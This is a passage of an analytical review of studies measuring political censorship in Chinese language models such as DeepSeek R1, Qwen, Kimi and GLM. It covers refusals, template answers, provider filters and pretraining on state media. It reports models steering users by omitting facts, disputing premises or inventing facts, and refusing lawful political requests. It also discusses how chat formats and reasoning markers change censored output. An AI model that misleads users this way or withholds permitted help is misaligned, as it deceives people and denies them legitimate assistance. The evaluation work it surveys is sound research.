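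A filter is the likely cause when a question with no obvious political content, such as one about Nintendo's cash flow, produces a refusal, or when three models fail on the same passage. The best test is still to run the same weights on another host that has not added its own filter.

Official framing is harder to trace because it causes no error or interruption. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Chinese why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had lost his post. Four answers cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. The other described a "normal cadre rotation exchange" and denied that he had been dismissed. They attribute that answer to training. But web search was on, so Qwen may have taken the wording from a page it retrieved, and only a test without search could rule that out.

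## What DeepSeek-R1's weights do outside DeepSeek's service

Tests of R1 outside DeepSeek's service, where the company's filters cannot interfere, have produced contradictory results. In the largest test, Naseh and colleagues asked R1 thousands of political questions and almost always got a template answer or a refusal. In a later audit, R1 running on Amazon's cloud answered 100 questions about China much as American and European models did. Both teams nominally tested the same model, and neither explains the difference.

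Tests that go through DeepSeek's own API can't establish what the weights do outside its service. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used the API to ask R1 to comment on 646 sensitive subjects for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). Some requests returned only a "Content Exists Risk" error, which Spörer also got later, so it isn't known what the model would have written.

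### The 10,030 prompts

Naseh and colleagues took their topics from China Digital Times, a bilingual outlet that archives articles after Chinese websites delete them. They collected 1,965 deleted articles, built a list of sensitive keywords from the outlet's material, and used ChatGPT to reduce the list to 96 topics. The topics include people such as Xi Jinping, events such as the Tiananmen protests, and broad subjects such as Taiwan.

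OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions on these topics. The researchers found many more in two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million entries, by selecting clear English questions about China that contained one of the keywords. After the safety check with non-Chinese models, they gave the remaining questions to R1 and kept the roughly 10,030 that it censored.

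The set can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. R1 censored 100% of the prompts because the researchers' last step was to discard every prompt it answered. R1's true rate would be 91% if 11,000 questions had reached that step and 25% if 40,000 had, and the finished set could look the same in both cases. They do not report how many Twitter and Reddit questions reached that step.

The prompt set also makes other models look less censored by comparison, because the prompts weren't selected to trigger censorship in those models. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, censored about 13% of the prompts, and the small distilled models censored under 1%.

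GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and those that remain make up 10.3% of the final set, or about 1,033 prompts. R1 therefore censored at least 89% of the questions GPT-4o wrote. The real rate is probably a little higher, because the safety check may have removed some of the missing 131 before R1 saw them.

### A fairer test

The researchers also ran a test without this problem. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each of the 96 topics, and counted R1's responses to all 2,880.

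| Share of a topic's 30 questions that R1 censored | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 66 |
| More than 90%, but not all | 20 |
| 90% or less | 10 |

The lowest censorship rates that Naseh and colleagues single out are 77% for the Dalai Lama, 73% for a topic that combines smog with the case of Lei Yang (who died in police custody in 2016), and 67% for the Great Leap Forward. If these three are the lowest of all, the table implies that R1 censored between 96% and 98% of the whole set.

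Thirty questions per topic are enough to show that the censorship rate is very high, but too few to rank topics with similar rates. A model that censored 90% of all possible questions about a topic would censor 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$), so with 96 topics a few perfect scores could easily be luck. The lower rate for the Great Leap Forward is harder to attribute to chance. It may be partly because the Party has admitted making mistakes in that period, so its official position leaves more to discuss, although this would not explain the result for the Dalai Lama.

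The 96% also describes R1 only on subjects that somebody had already censored, because the topics all come from material that Chinese websites had deleted. It is weak evidence about how R1 handles questions on China in general. The automated judge was told to count only refusals and slogan-like answers that do not address the question, and to pass partial answers and factual errors. If R1 discussed the Great Leap Forward at length but left out the famine, that answer should count as uncensored. The true rate on these topics could therefore be higher than 96% under the broader definition of political control.

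### Mostly slogans, and mostly about questions

Of the 10,030 censored responses, 97.3% were template answers and 2.7% were refusals. The reasoning block was empty in both kinds of response. When the researchers asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 gave no history of the movement and replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come.

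Selecting only prompts that R1 censored does not distort this split much, because a prompt could qualify with either kind of response. The split does vary somewhat with the source of the question. Refusals made up 1.0% of censored responses to Twitter questions and 7.8% of censored responses to questions GPT-4o wrote.

To test other languages, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate all 10,030 prompts.

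| Language of the prompt | Censored | Refusals, as a share of censored responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The English figure should not be ranked with the others, because it would be somewhat lower if the researchers had chosen the prompts differently. The Chinese figure is meaningful. R1 had already censored these questions in English, and it censored all but about 43 of the 10,030 when asked in Chinese. In Chinese it almost never refused outright and instead gave the official position, whereas in English it had sometimes said that it could not answer.

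R1 censored most of the questions in Farsi, though a list of English and Chinese keywords would catch few of them, so the behaviour must depend at least partly on meaning. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the falling rates in Korean and Farsi may reflect how much the training that installed the censorship focused on each language. That is plausible, and would fit training examples mostly in Chinese and English. But R1 may also understand Farsi less well, and a translation can lose the phrasing that made a question sensitive.

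R1 showed no sign of censorship when summarising or translating sensitive text. The researchers tested this with the deleted articles, which they first translated into English, and with 55 Wikipedia pages on the same topics. Spörer's annual reports suggest that DeepSeek's API filter reacts to words anywhere in the request. The weights, by contrast, react mainly to direct political questions.

### R1 on Amazon's servers

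In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether a model's answers on a given subject stand out from those of other companies' models. They instructed GPT-4o to write 100 adversarial questions on ten China-related topics, then put the questions to eight systems. Two of these were R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service and through Bedrock, Amazon's model rental service. The other six were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's chatbot.

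They scored the answers in two ways. For the first, a separate program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. A model's score is the average distance between its answers and everybody else's. With $N$ questions, $K$ models and $e_i^{(j)}$ for the embedding of model $j$'s answer to question $i$, the score is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \text{cosdist}\left(e_i^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\right).$$

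For the second, two other language models graded each answer on scales of up to ten points, from neutral to fully censored. The researchers compared each grade with the median grade of the other models' answers to the same question, then took the median of those differences over all the questions.

| System | Average distance from the other models | Typical grade relative to the others (GPT-5.2 / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
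|---|---|---|
| R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | +6 / +7 |
| R1, Amazon | 0.0286 | −0.5 / 0 |
| The six other systems | 0.0259 to 0.0287 | −0.5 / 0 |

R1 differed greatly from the other models when run on DeepSeek's service, but fell in the middle of the group on Amazon's. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, so the gap is specific to Chinese subjects.

The grades alone would be weak evidence that R1 on Amazon was uncensored, because a median can stay the same even if a large minority of answers differ. If R1 had given template answers to 40 of the 100 questions and ordinary answers to 60, its median difference could still have been zero. The average distance is more useful, because 40 template answers should have raised it noticeably. A few template answers could have gone undetected, but not a share close to the 96% or more that Naseh and colleagues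 found. Both scores measure how closely the Amazon answers resembled the other models' answers, not whether they were accurate.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum take the gap as evidence that a provider's deployment policies can change behaviour independently of the underlying model. That would be the natural explanation for QwQ-32B, which was stricter on Alibaba's own site. It is incomplete for R1, because R1's weights produced template answers in the earlier study. DeepSeek may be adding censorship on its service, but something about the Amazon setup may also be removing censorship that the weights would otherwise show.

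China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, offers some support for the Amazon result. It describes the original R1 as exploring sensitive questions on their own terms in a long list of points, sometimes explaining China's view. It associates template answers with R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025. Even so, it found that the original R1 gave complete answers to only 30% of its questions in Chinese. The DeepSeek model that Kevin Xu tried on Nebius also refused his question about 1989. Running a DeepSeek model outside the company's service is evidently not enough by itself to remove the censorship.

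### The American government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, published its own test in September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' APIs. This means that DeepSeek's filters played no part in the test. CAISI can only have run the weights of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those of the other three.

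CAISI's evaluation mostly covered ability, cost and security. According to the security news site iHLS, the political part used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. CAISI looked for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Party's narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

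The percentages behind the "four times" figure are low. Ticong reports that V3.1 matched the misleading narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. These are not figures for R1, and NIST's summary does not break the fourfold result down by model.

A 12% score is compatible with a 96% censorship rate because the two studies count different things. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), which used a later version of the test, defines the score as the average share of Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If CAISI listed eight talking points for a question about Taiwan, a template answer that asserted one of them and ignored the question would score 12.5%. A flat refusal would presumably score zero, the same as a full and accurate answer. The score therefore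 indicates how much official content to expect, but not how often the model will dodge the question.

In that December test, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested, a group that includes the original R1. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so the 26% is not evidence of an increase over the earlier scores.

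CAISI had a stake in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary introduced the September report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and its other findings all favoured American models. Still, the political numbers are modest, and they are consistent with Naseh and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's weights lean towards official positions even when run without DeepSeek's software. They are less useful for deciding between that study and the Amazon audit, because a copy of R1 that answered most questions properly but occasionally gave the Party's account might get a low CAISI score and still look unremarkable next to Claude and Llama.

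### What could explain the Amazon result

The most likely explanation is the chat format. Before a model receives a question, the host's software wraps it in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some formats also include the marker that opens the reasoning block, or otherwise cause the model to start reasoning. This could matter a great deal for R1, because the reasoning block was empty in every censored response that Naseh and colleagues collected. They also found that once R1 started to reason, it nearly always gave a full answer. Arbabi and Kerschbaum do not report the format Amazon used, but if it made R1 reason first, most of the template answers could disappear without any change to the weights.

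Another possible explanation is that a host or researcher placed a hidden message before the question. A message asking for balanced, factual answers might be enough to shift R1 away from slogans. The audit does not report whether there was such a message or whether Amazon's optional safety filters were on. The filters would not explain why R1 gave so many answers, because they block answers.

Sampling settings are a much weaker candidate. The main one is temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. If the model gives two options scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the first has probability

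$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. Suppose that at $T = 1$ R1 closes its reasoning block immediately 95% of the time and starts reasoning the other 5%. At 0.6, the setting DeepSeek's developers recommend for the distilled models, it would close the block 99% of the time. At 1.3, which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used, it would still do so 91% of the time. No temperature could bring the favoured option below half, so this setting can't turn a model that nearly always gives template answers into one that rarely does.

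The weights might differ, since Amazon could be running R1 at lower numerical precision or have changed it in some other way, and customers cannot check. Naseh and colleagues state that they ran all their experiments on openly released models, and they name Microsoft's Azure as the host for DeepSeek-V3, but they give neither a host nor settings for R1. An unusual setup in their experiments could therefore explain the discrepancy just as well as one at Amazon.

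Finally, the two teams asked different questions, and the audit's included leading and hypothetical ones. R1 did not censor summaries or translations, which shows that the form of a request can matter. But the difference in questions probably explains only part of the gap, because GPT-4o wrote the audit's questions specifically to provoke censorship, and R1 handled GPT-4o's questions in the earlier study very badly.

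| Explanation | What a test should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chat format | The downloaded weights switch between template answers and full ones when only the format changes |
| Added instructions | The downloaded weights answer properly with the extra message and revert without it |
| Sampling settings | Changing only the temperature makes most template answers disappear |
| Different weights | The downloaded weights still give template answers under Amazon's exact format, message and settings |
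| Different questions | R1 on Amazon gives template answers to the 2,880 balanced questions |

One experiment could cover most of this. A team with enough hardware for R1, which has 671 billion parameters, could download the original weights and ask the 2,880 questions in two chat formats, each with and without an added message, for a total of 11,520 answers. They would then send the same questions to R1 on Amazon. They would need to save the raw text, including markers, because a host's software may hide an empty reasoning block from the customer. An easier first step would be to check whether R1 reasoned before every one of the 100 answers that Arbabi and Kerschbaum already have from Amazon. If it did, the chat format or an added message would be the most likely cause. If many of the reasoning blocks were empty and the answers were still good, the format is probably not the cause, and the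 team would need to examine the weights on Amazon more closely.

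## How Qwen, Kimi and later DeepSeek models differ

Chinese models other than R1 handle political questions in very different ways. GLM-4-9B, a small model from Zhipu, answers most of them accurately in Chinese, while a Qwen model of similar size almost always gives the Party's account. DeepSeek's models also changed a great deal in the first half of 2025. All of these companies work under the same rules, so they must have made different choices somewhere in training.

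Those choices could involve pretraining as well as post-training, so comparing two models that one developer built on the same base is more informative than comparing two from different companies. The table shows which results a provider's filter could have affected.

| Test | Where the models ran | Could a provider's filter affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, nine small models | Downloaded weights | No |
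| Frank, screen of 46 models | OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests to many hosts | Yes |
| SpeechMap's DeepSeek test, reported by China Media Project | Not stated | Possibly |
| CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, published by NIST | Not stated | Possibly |
| Liu and colleagues, ten models | Online services for at least some models | Yes, and blocks count as refusals |

### Four small models in Chinese

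The 128 Chinese answers that Frank's reviewers coded come from 16 hostile prompts, one accusatory and one provocative on each of eight subjects, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The 32 answers per model appear to be two rounds of the same 16 prompts, one with the unmodified model and one after a small change to its internal activity that was unrelated to politics. Official framing appeared in 29 of 64 answers in each round, so the change made no difference overall. The percentages are therefore based on 16 different questions per model.

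| Model | Official framing | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| R1, distilled 7B version (DeepSeek) | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |

The second model, which Frank labels DeepSeek-R1, is one of R1's small distilled versions and started out as a Qwen model. The two models with the most official framing are therefore related. The 78% could come from Alibaba's training, from R1's outputs or from both, and it is weak evidence about the full R1.

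Microsoft's Phi is a useful control. It answered accurately only a third of the time and evaded questions more often than any of the Chinese models, so a low accuracy score in Chinese may just mean that a small model lacks the ability to answer or is cautious about provocative questions. The rate of official framing distinguishes the models much better than accuracy does, at 94% for Qwen and 9% for Phi.

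GLM-4 shows that a company can train a small model under Chinese rules, presumably on plenty of Chinese text, and still get mostly factual answers in Chinese. Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda). Excluding refusals, GLM-4's answers to the Chinese prompts averaged 1.08, while those of another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1-9B, averaged 3.75.

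According to Frank, the two models share an architecture but differ in post-training, where GLM-Z1 received RL for reasoning. That makes post-training the most likely source of the gap. But models with the same architecture can start from different pretrained weights, and the test was small, with 16 prompts and one automated judge. It's unclear why training in reasoning would produce official framing, unless Zhipu added political examples at the same time.

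GLM-Z1's answers also depend on the language of the question. It gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, so it had evidently learned the facts, at least in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

This could be the result of post-training examples that were mostly in Chinese. It could also come from pretraining, because Chinese censors have already removed a lot from the Chinese text available online. Nor is the pattern unique to Chinese developers: Phi refused none of the English prompts and about a fifth of the Chinese ones. (The English set includes milder wordings, which may account for some of that.)

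A similar split between developers appears on another set of 90 questions about censored subjects. GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo models give fairly honest answers, though Kimi shows some signs of control, while Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods. The set is somewhat unfair to Qwen because its questions are the ones Qwen3-32B answered with the most falsehoods. Other developers' models would look better on it even if they were just as controlled on other questions.

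### How Kimi-K2 went from 88 points to 9

Frank also screened 46 models through OpenRouter and got usable data from 38. He paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. For example, he paired a question about Tiananmen with one about the Kent State shootings of 1970, when American soldiers killed four students. A model's score is the share of China questions it censored minus the share of paired questions it censored, so a model that censors both at the same rate scores zero.

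| Model | Score with 8 pairs | Score with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

Kimi-K2 looked like one of the most controlled models after the first round but close to neutral after the second, when it and 28 others scored within ten points of zero. Only ERNIE, Qwen3-8B (also +74), Amazon's Nova (+38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (+21) still scored above 20.

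Noise can't explain Kimi-K2's fall of 79 points. Frank attributes the swings to noise because, with eight pairs, one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points. But if Kimi-K2 really censored about 9% of such questions, the chance of it censoring seven out of eight would be less than one in a million. Something else probably changed between the rounds, such as the choice of questions, the host that OpenRouter used, or the handling of failed requests. For instance, if a filter blocked requests in the first round, those errors could have looked like refusals by the model.

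A model that scores near zero may still use official framing in its answers. The main screen used the English prompts, and several of the models Frank ran himself behaved much worse in Chinese. The screen mainly shows that Kimi-K2 did not single out China much in English in that round of testing.

### From R1 to R1-0528

DeepSeek's updates give the best evidence of change over time. SpeechMap, a non-profit that tests what chatbots will discuss, put 50 China-related questions to successive DeepSeek models in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI judge sorted the replies into complete answers, evasions and outright denials. China Media Project reports these results for the questions in Chinese:

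| Model | Release | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

R1-0528 completely answered one of 50 questions and gave evasive answers to most of the others. China Media Project found the same pattern when it asked its own questions. The original R1 listed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in some detail, leaning slightly towards the official view. R1-0528 began by asserting that China's claims were well founded in history and law, then praised the country's responsible approach.

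In Chinese, R1-0528 also avoided some subjects that had little to do with China. Asked about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it replied as a foreign ministry spokesman normally would, that China does not comment on America's domestic affairs.

R1-0528 was relatively open in English, and slightly more open than the original R1 on SpeechMap's questions. There were exceptions on territory, such as the template answers both versions gave in English about Arunachal Pradesh, which India administers and China claims.

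DeepSeek built R1 and R1-0528 on the same V3 base model, so the original pretraining text can't explain why they behave differently. A fall from 15 complete answers to one is much too large to be chance. A filter is an unlikely cause, because filters usually block or delete text, and the answers that replaced the complete ones were mostly template prose. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek changed something in post-training between January and May.

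The size of the change is less certain. R1's behaviour seems to depend heavily on how a host runs it, and in Naseh and colleagues' tests its weights already gave template answers to nearly every sensitive question in Chinese. If SpeechMap's host ran R1 in a way that made it more open, the drop to 2% would partly reflect a change in setup. The 52% for V3 is also hard to use as evidence about pretraining, because although China Media Project calls V3 a base model, SpeechMap probably tested the version that DeepSeek had already trained as an assistant.

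China Media Project attributes the tightening to DeepSeek's sudden fame. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January and attended a symposium with Xi in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. In March the company released V3-0324, which SpeechMap also found more evasive than the original V3. The timing is consistent with China Media Project's explanation, and government customers would be a good reason to retrain, but no public evidence shows that officials asked the company to do so.

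DeepSeek may also have reused training material across generations. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) records a reply from DeepSeek-V2.5 about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", the same sentence R1's weights use to refuse. DeepSeek pretrained V3, R1's foundation, separately from V2.5, so the simplest explanation for the shared sentence is that DeepSeek reused fine-tuning examples. However, V3's pretraining text could also have contained refusals from earlier DeepSeek models.

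### Refusing less and steering more

A model steers when it answers a question but pushes the official account, for example by leaving out a massacre or treating a contested claim as settled. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* lists three problems with the answers Chinese models give when they don't refuse: disputing the question's premise, omitting important information and inventing facts. A user who doesn't know the subject may mistake an answer with any of these problems for an ordinary one.

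Developers have a good reason to prefer steering because it helps a model stay under the national standard's 5% limit on refusing questions it should answer.

Frank argues that steering has been replacing refusal within the Qwen family. These results come from downloaded weights and the 16 Chinese prompts:

| Model | Release | Refusals, of 16 | Steering score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
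| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The table only modestly supports a trend. Refusals rose before they fell, and the differences amount to three or four answers. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies were short scripts that the automated judge also marked as refusals, so its real refusal count may be two. Steering was already close to the maximum in 2024, when the oldest model refused only once. Alibaba also changed the pretraining data between generations, so even a clearer trend wouldn't show which training stage was responsible.

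The results show that steering is Qwen's main form of control, at least in the small models and in Chinese. Every model scored about 1 on the paired questions about other countries, so a model that gave pure propaganda about Tiananmen could still write a neutral account of Kent State. This makes a general habit of siding with governments an unlikely explanation. The maximum score of 5.00 warrants some caution, because nobody checked the scores against human ratings and automated judges tend to overestimate political evasion.

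Developers had already taken different approaches by late 2024. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused more often for Chinese figures than for others. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo rarely refused but seemed to leave out more about them.

The evidence on ERNIE is thin. Noels and colleagues counted an omission only when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English answers, accusations of crimes reached that threshold for only nine of 57 Chinese figures. ERNIE also gave shorter answers in general, which would increase its omissions on any subject.

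### Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They tested whether the models would help with lawful political activity, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models would describe history accurately.

The test contains 216 political requests on 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. Half are for help organising other people, such as for a petition or a strike, and half are for help with research and writing that one person does alone. Within each half, some requests come from supporters of the government's policy and others from opponents. Each request appears in a Chinese, a foreign and a fictional setting. The table gives refusal rates for requests in English.

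| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek, Doubao) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

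The Chinese models refused more when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. Averaged over the three settings, they refused 53.7% of requests to organise in favour of a policy and 41.7% of requests to criticise one without organising anyone. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors also treat the two differently, often leaving criticism up but removing posts that could bring people together. The models seem to draw this distinction loosely, since 41.7% is still a high refusal rate for individual criticism. In a separate test in Chinese, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone, so the broad refusals look more like a cautious policy than a failure to understand the requests.

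When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese and foreign settings shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that the models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English. Qwen's small models also controlled their Chinese answers mostly without refusing.

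These results do not show how much of the control is in the weights. Liu and colleagues counted platform blocks as refusals, including Alibaba's "data_inspection_failed" error, and they say their experiments can't separate the model's behavior from the serving software's. They note that the gap also appears in the two small open-weight models. But that gap is only about 15 points, compared with 23 for the American models, and it averages a Chinese model with Meta's Llama. Some extra caution about China may be common to many models, but the much larger gap in the Chinese group needs a specific explanation, and filters could account for part of it.

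They also ran the models with reasoning switched off. This could greatly affect the results if newer models resemble R1, which nearly always gave a full answer once it began to reason.

### Government tests since 2025

The American government's test results complicate Kimi's reputation for openness. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot released that month. NIST reports that, in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party talking points, the same share as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

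Frank's screen found little sign of control in Kimi-K2, but it used English prompts and an earlier model. The two results are compatible if Moonshot's controls apply mainly in Chinese. Moonshot could also have tightened them between the two releases, as DeepSeek seems to have done with R1-0528. Testing both Kimi models on the same Chinese questions would settle which explanation is right, but nobody has published such a test.

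CAISI's later reports on Chinese models have focused on other topics. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware in April and could have tested the weights without DeepSeek's filters, but the published evaluation covers only ability and cost. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither report gives a political score, so there is no official measurement of whether DeepSeek and Moonshot have tightened or relaxed their controls in their newest models.

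An independent audit of Kimi K3 comes closer to the comparison researchers need. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model on Moonshot's service with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and tested the official weights on another company's servers with reasoning off and no filter. If K3 refused a political question in only one setup, either the filter or the reasoning mode could be the cause. Testing the official weights with reasoning on as well would help separate the two.

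## What pretraining data contributes

Chinese developers pretrain their models partly on text from a web that the government has censored for decades, so a model could acquire a political slant before anyone trains it to answer questions. Pretraining seems to tilt answers towards the Chinese government's positions, even in American models, but it explains refusals poorly.

### Deleting one account or repeating the other

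Suppose 100 web pages discuss the invented Sarnovo strike. Forty describe the shooting and 60 give only the government's account. A model that fitted these pages perfectly would describe the shooting about 40% of the time. If censors delete 30 of the 40 pages, the share falls to 10 in 70, or 14%. If newspapers instead publish the government's account on another 180 pages, the share falls to 40 in 280, which is also 14%.

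The two models would lean the same way but differ in what they could learn about the shooting. All 40 pages that mention it remain after the extra publications, but only ten remain after the deletions, and there might be none for a less famous event. Deletion can therefore keep a model from learning about an event, while repetition mainly affects which account the model gives.

Pan and Xu note that material about protests and other collective action is largely absent from Chinese digital text. Official sources fill the space, for example on Baidu Baike, the main Chinese alternative to Wikipedia. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reports that Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names, reviewers check edits before publication, and pages on national leaders and political events have to cite state media.

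### State media in a public training set

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), measures how much text scripted or curated by the Chinese state ends up in training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for pretraining, for documents that share runs of five words with known state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, a rate roughly 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The 24% figure probably matters more, because a model's answers about Xi Jinping depend mostly on text about Xi Jinping.

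Commercial models seem to have trained on the same material. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text from CulturaX.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B. They chose it because its original data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to a Fortune article, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …* (Osmonbekov, 2026). After only 6,400 state-media documents, the new model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of Chinese-language comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. After 64,000 documents, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

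This shows that pretraining can move a model towards official positions without any example answers. The same 6,400 documents would probably have less effect in practice, because Llama received them last and in concentrated form, whereas a developer would mix them with a vast amount of other text.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know each answer's original language, rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov's figures for individual models range from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A separate audit of 37 countries found a similar pattern wherever press freedom was low. That result is only a correlation,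 but it makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

The models in these comparisons are American, so Chinese rules did not require their developers to add the slant. Pretraining data can evidently produce some official framing on its own, though perhaps not much. On Frank's hostile Chinese prompts, Microsoft's Phi rarely used official framing, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B almost always did. Alibaba may have trained on more state media and less foreign reporting than Microsoft, which could explain part of the gap. But GLM-4-9B presumably also learned from plenty of Chinese text, and it used no official framing.

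### The same question in two scripts

Translating a question between Chinese and English can change its meaning or tone, so Ahmed and colleagues compared two ways of writing Chinese instead. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. A model therefore learns simplified characters from a more heavily censored part of the web, but a question can keep the same words and grammar in both scripts.

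Seven American models were asked to describe 1,147 sensitive subjects, including 582 keywords that trigger censorship on Chinese platforms and 500 political prisoners, along with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. Each model got every question ten times in simplified Chinese characters and ten times in traditional ones. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but when asked in traditional characters, it described camps and genocide.

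The researchers scored the answers with a classifier trained to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. It might have learned only the two encyclopedias' house styles, so they also tested it on news. It labelled 93% of 3,007 state-media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the New York Times as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%.

| Models | More answers labelled as censored in simplified characters? | Significant difference on ordinary nouns? |
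|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No, more in traditional characters | No |

The classifier results therefore clearly support the hypothesis in three of the seven models. Llama's result might come from something other than politics, since its answers about ordinary nouns also differed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show censorship bias, but that total combines four measures, and for one of them, refusals, they count a difference in either direction.

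More exposure to censored text, which is more common in simplified characters, did not consistently make the models refuse more. They refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused more in simplified characters. (The paper's text mentions only GPT-4o as an exception, but its totals show that Gemini 1.5 Pro is one too.) Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, which suggests ordinary safety training.

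### What developers say they remove

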